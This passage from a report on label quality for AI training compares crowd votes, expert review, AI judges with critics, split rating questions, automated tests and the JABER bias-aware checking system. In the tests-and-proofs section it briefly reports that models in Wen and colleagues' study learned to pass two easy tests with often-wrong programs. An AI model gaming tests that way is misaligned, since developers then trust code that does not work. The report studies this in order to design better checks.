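Experts are most useful where ordinary raters tend to be wrong, as with subtle translation errors. Suppose a developer has 1,000 items and a budget of 5,000 crowd labels. An expert is right 90% of the time, and each expert label costs as much as ten crowd labels. The crowd is right 70% of the time on 800 ordinary items and 30% of the time on the other 200, which are misleading.

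| How the developer spends the budget | Labels right |
|---|---|
| Five crowd votes on every item | 70.2% |
| One crowd vote on every item, and experts on 400 random items | 73.2% |
| One crowd vote on every item, and experts on all the misleading items and 200 others | 78.0% |

Experts improve the labels here even when the developer chooses their items at random, but they help more if the developer can find the misleading items. Close votes don't identify those items, because the crowd splits about 70 to 30 whether or not an item is misleading. The subject is a better guide, so a developer could send questions about medical doses to clinicians and questions about security to security specialists. Dorner and Hardt also recommend matching raters to items they know about. A random audit can show which subjects need experts. If experts check 200 randomly chosen items and find the crowd wrong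 on 20% of them, the crowd's true error rate is probably within six percentage points of that, provided the experts are right.

AI judges are a cheaper way to choose items for human review. In *ACT as Human* (2025), one AI model labels everything, a critic model selects the labels most likely to be wrong, and people check those. If the AI labels are 85% accurate, people would need to review 15% of them with a perfect critic. Real critics miss some errors, so models trained on the resulting data did slightly worse than models trained on fully correct labels. Adding a 10% buffer to the human budget almost closed this gap on four of six datasets and narrowed it on the other two.

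A developer could also send experts the items on which an AI judge disagrees with the crowd. Suppose the crowd is wrong on 20% of items and the AI judge on 10%. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 26% of items, and expert review leaves 2% of labels wrong. If every one of the AI's errors is also a crowd error, they disagree on 10% of items, and 10% of labels remain wrong after review. The second case needs less than half as much expert work and looks more reassuring because the AI and the crowd agree more often, but it leaves five times as many errors.

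Adding more AI judges does little to fix errors they share, as Kohli's tests showed, but AI judges are better suited to estimating opinion. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) found that one AI estimate of a group's view was about as accurate as the average answer of three to five people from that group. One person's answer depends partly on personal taste, while an AI estimate can be close to the group's average even if it is somewhat biased. Averaging more people's answers reduces this random variation, but sampling the same AI model again does little to reduce its bias. The study measured accuracy against the group's opinion, so it doesn't show that the AI estimate would be right about a fact the group gets wrong.

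### Splitting the question

A developer can also make the task easier by asking about accuracy, safety and tone separately. Raters in *Safe RLHF* agreed more often on helpfulness and on safety than on overall preference, with agreement rates that imply kappas of 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23 respectively. If their errors were independent, kappa would equal the signal per label, (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that a rater is right. Each separate answer would then carry more signal than an overall one, so splitting the question would be worthwhile even if it doubled the cost. The calculation overstates the benefit if raters agree partly because they share errors.

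Separate answers also let the developer decide how much each fault matters. A developer who trains on an overall rating adopts the raters' weights, and the raters in Hosking and colleagues' study penalised refusals far more than factual errors. With separate answers, the developer can penalise factual errors more, and can pay an expert to check the facts while the crowd judges the tone.

But splitting the question doesn't help raters notice an error hidden by an assertive tone. Hosking and colleagues think that precise instructions, several examples and trained, knowledgeable raters could partly prevent one judgement from influencing another.

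### More time and better evidence

Giving raters more time can help more than hiring more of them. In the earlier example of two long proofs, one with a flaw, a rater who checked a quarter of the flawed proof had competence 0.44. Checking half raised it to 0.58, and checking all of it would raise it to 0.86. If cost is proportional to reading time, 10,000 quarter readings cost as much as 5,000 half readings or 2,500 full readings. The majority of the quarter readings would favour the flawed proof. The half readings have a signal of 128 and the full readings about 1,300. Fewer, slower judgements are better here because careful reading catches an error that most hurried raters miss.

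An AI assistant might provide some of the same benefit at lower cost, depending on what it shows the rater. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes earlier findings that showing people AI-generated labels made them more confident but no faster, and drew them towards the AI's answer. Its method instead shows a human jury two conflicting AI outputs, so there is no single suggestion to accept. Similarly, Jain and colleagues found that raters relied on an AI fact-checker more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. A critique that points to a suspicious line of a proof gives the rater something to check, while a verdict alone encourages them to agree. Critiques can still lead raters to make the same error if they all see the same mistaken one.

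### Tests and proofs

Where a program or a formal rule can check quality, the developer may not need raters' opinions. In the code study, tests supplied the gold labels, and a developer could run the same kind of tests on any number of new programs at almost no cost. Wen and colleagues' comparison suggested that rewarding correctness directly also makes a model's remaining mistakes less misleading.

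Tests can all miss the same fault, just as raters can. If a faulty program has an independent 30% chance of failing each test, it passes two tests 49% of the time but ten tests only 3% of the time. If the fault appears only with an empty input and no test uses one, the program passes every time. Wen and colleagues' models learned to pass two easy tests with programs that were often wrong. A developer therefore needs varied tests more than many tests, and should keep some out of training.

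A formal proof checker covers every case, but only for the statement it receives. Someone still has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended theorem. People must also decide what a program should do and whether its code is readable. Automatic checks leave raters with fewer questions, and many of the rest concern taste, usefulness or the purpose of the task. Others are factual but can't be tested automatically, such as whether a summary of a medical scan omits the most important finding.

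### JABER

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, propose a system that decides when another opinion is worth getting. It starts with one label and jointly tracks whether the label is correct and whether a shared bias, such as a preference for longer replies, is affecting the judges. At each step it can accept the label, ask another judge whether the label is right, obtain a new label, send the item to an arbiter, or leave it unresolved.

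With a single bias, the probability that another judge supports the current label is

σ(w + s) if the label is correct, and σ(−w + s) if it is wrong,

where w measures the judge's reliability and s is the push that the bias gives towards the label, which is zero if the bias is inactive. Suppose w is 1 and an active bias adds 2. A judge supports a correct label without bias with probability σ(1), or 73%. A wrong label with an active bias gets exactly the same support, because −1 + 2 is also 1.

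More judges of this kind can't separate these two explanations. A method that treats their votes as independent will nevertheless become certain that the label is correct. Suppose JABER starts with a 70% probability that the label is correct and a 30% probability that the bias is active. If the support continues at the same rate, its confidence approaches

(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 84%

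and goes no higher. It then compares the cost of accepting that risk with the cost of a source that the bias affects less, planning several steps ahead.

In simulations, JABER reduced the combined cost of checks and errors by an average of 4.65% compared with a version that tracked the two unknowns separately. In another simulation with high penalties for errors, planning several steps ahead reduced this cost by 10.05% compared with planning one step ahead. These tests favour JABER because the researchers generated the judgements from its formula and gave it the correct settings. It still did better when they changed the shape of the formula. When the penalty for errors was low, however, it often saved money by accepting more wrong labels than the simpler version.

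The researchers also tested JABER on 40 factual claims from the FEVER dataset, using AI models for every judgement. They gave some judges background information that could be misleading. For one claim, about when *The Hobbit* was published, the background gave a date one day too late. Two judges followed it, and JABER estimated a 76% probability that their wrong answer was correct. It still paid for an arbiter, which looked up the evidence separately and restored the correct label.

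JABER made no errors on the 40 claims, but neither did several simpler methods. One of them obtained a new label for every claim and called the arbiter if the new label differed from the original. JABER cost 30% less than that method, but a plan that fixed the order of the checks in advance matched JABER's accuracy and cost exactly. JABER also cost 2.67% less than the version with separate probabilities, but 19% more when the researchers lowered the penalties.

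Two other experiments show when more opinions don't help and how evidence can replace them. On a difficult part of LLMBar, a test of AI judges, repeat judgements supported wrong labels almost as often as correct ones (68.5% and 68.8% of the time), so more of them would not have exposed the errors. On a set of health questions, an AI judge was right 92.5% of the time when researchers gave it a passage they had chosen because it supported the correct answer, and 80% of the time when it received two conflicting passages. Good evidence helped a lot, but finding the right passage was part of the problem.

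None of this shows how well JABER would work with paid raters. A developer would first need gold labels to measure how strongly each bias affects each kind of judge, and the system can't account for a bias missing from the model.

### The options compared

| Method | Error removed | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More items, one label each | Random | Strong for ranking models (Dorner and Hardt); mixed for training | One label and one new item each time |
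| Several labels per item | Random | Simulated noise; helps most with noisy labels or costly items (Sheng and colleagues) | Usually three to five labels per item |
| Extra labels for uncertain items | Random | 79.5% accuracy against 73.7%, with simulated noise (Sheng and colleagues) | Fewer wasted labels, but needs a trained model |
| Gold items | Random errors from careless raters; shared errors only if the gold items contain them | One experiment with 90 raters (Liu, Cai and colleagues) | Tens of test judgements per rater, and expert checking |
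| Experts on selected items | Both, where experts know more | Good for translation; budget results from simpler tasks | Assumed here to be ten times a crowd label |
| AI labels with human review | Both, except errors that the AI critic misses | Six datasets (*ACT as Human*) | Review of at least the share of AI labels that are wrong |
| Separate questions | Mainly random | Higher agreement in *Safe RLHF*; assertive text still misleads raters (Hosking and colleagues) | One answer per question |
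| More time, sources or critiques | Shared errors from missing evidence | Some support for showing evidence without a verdict | Longer judgements, or an AI assistant |
| Tests and proofs | Both, within what they cover | Strong for code, if the tests are thorough | High to set up, low to repeat |
| JABER | Shared errors from known biases | Simulations and 40 claims with AI judges (Yang and colleagues) | Gold labels for calibration, and a more independent arbiter |
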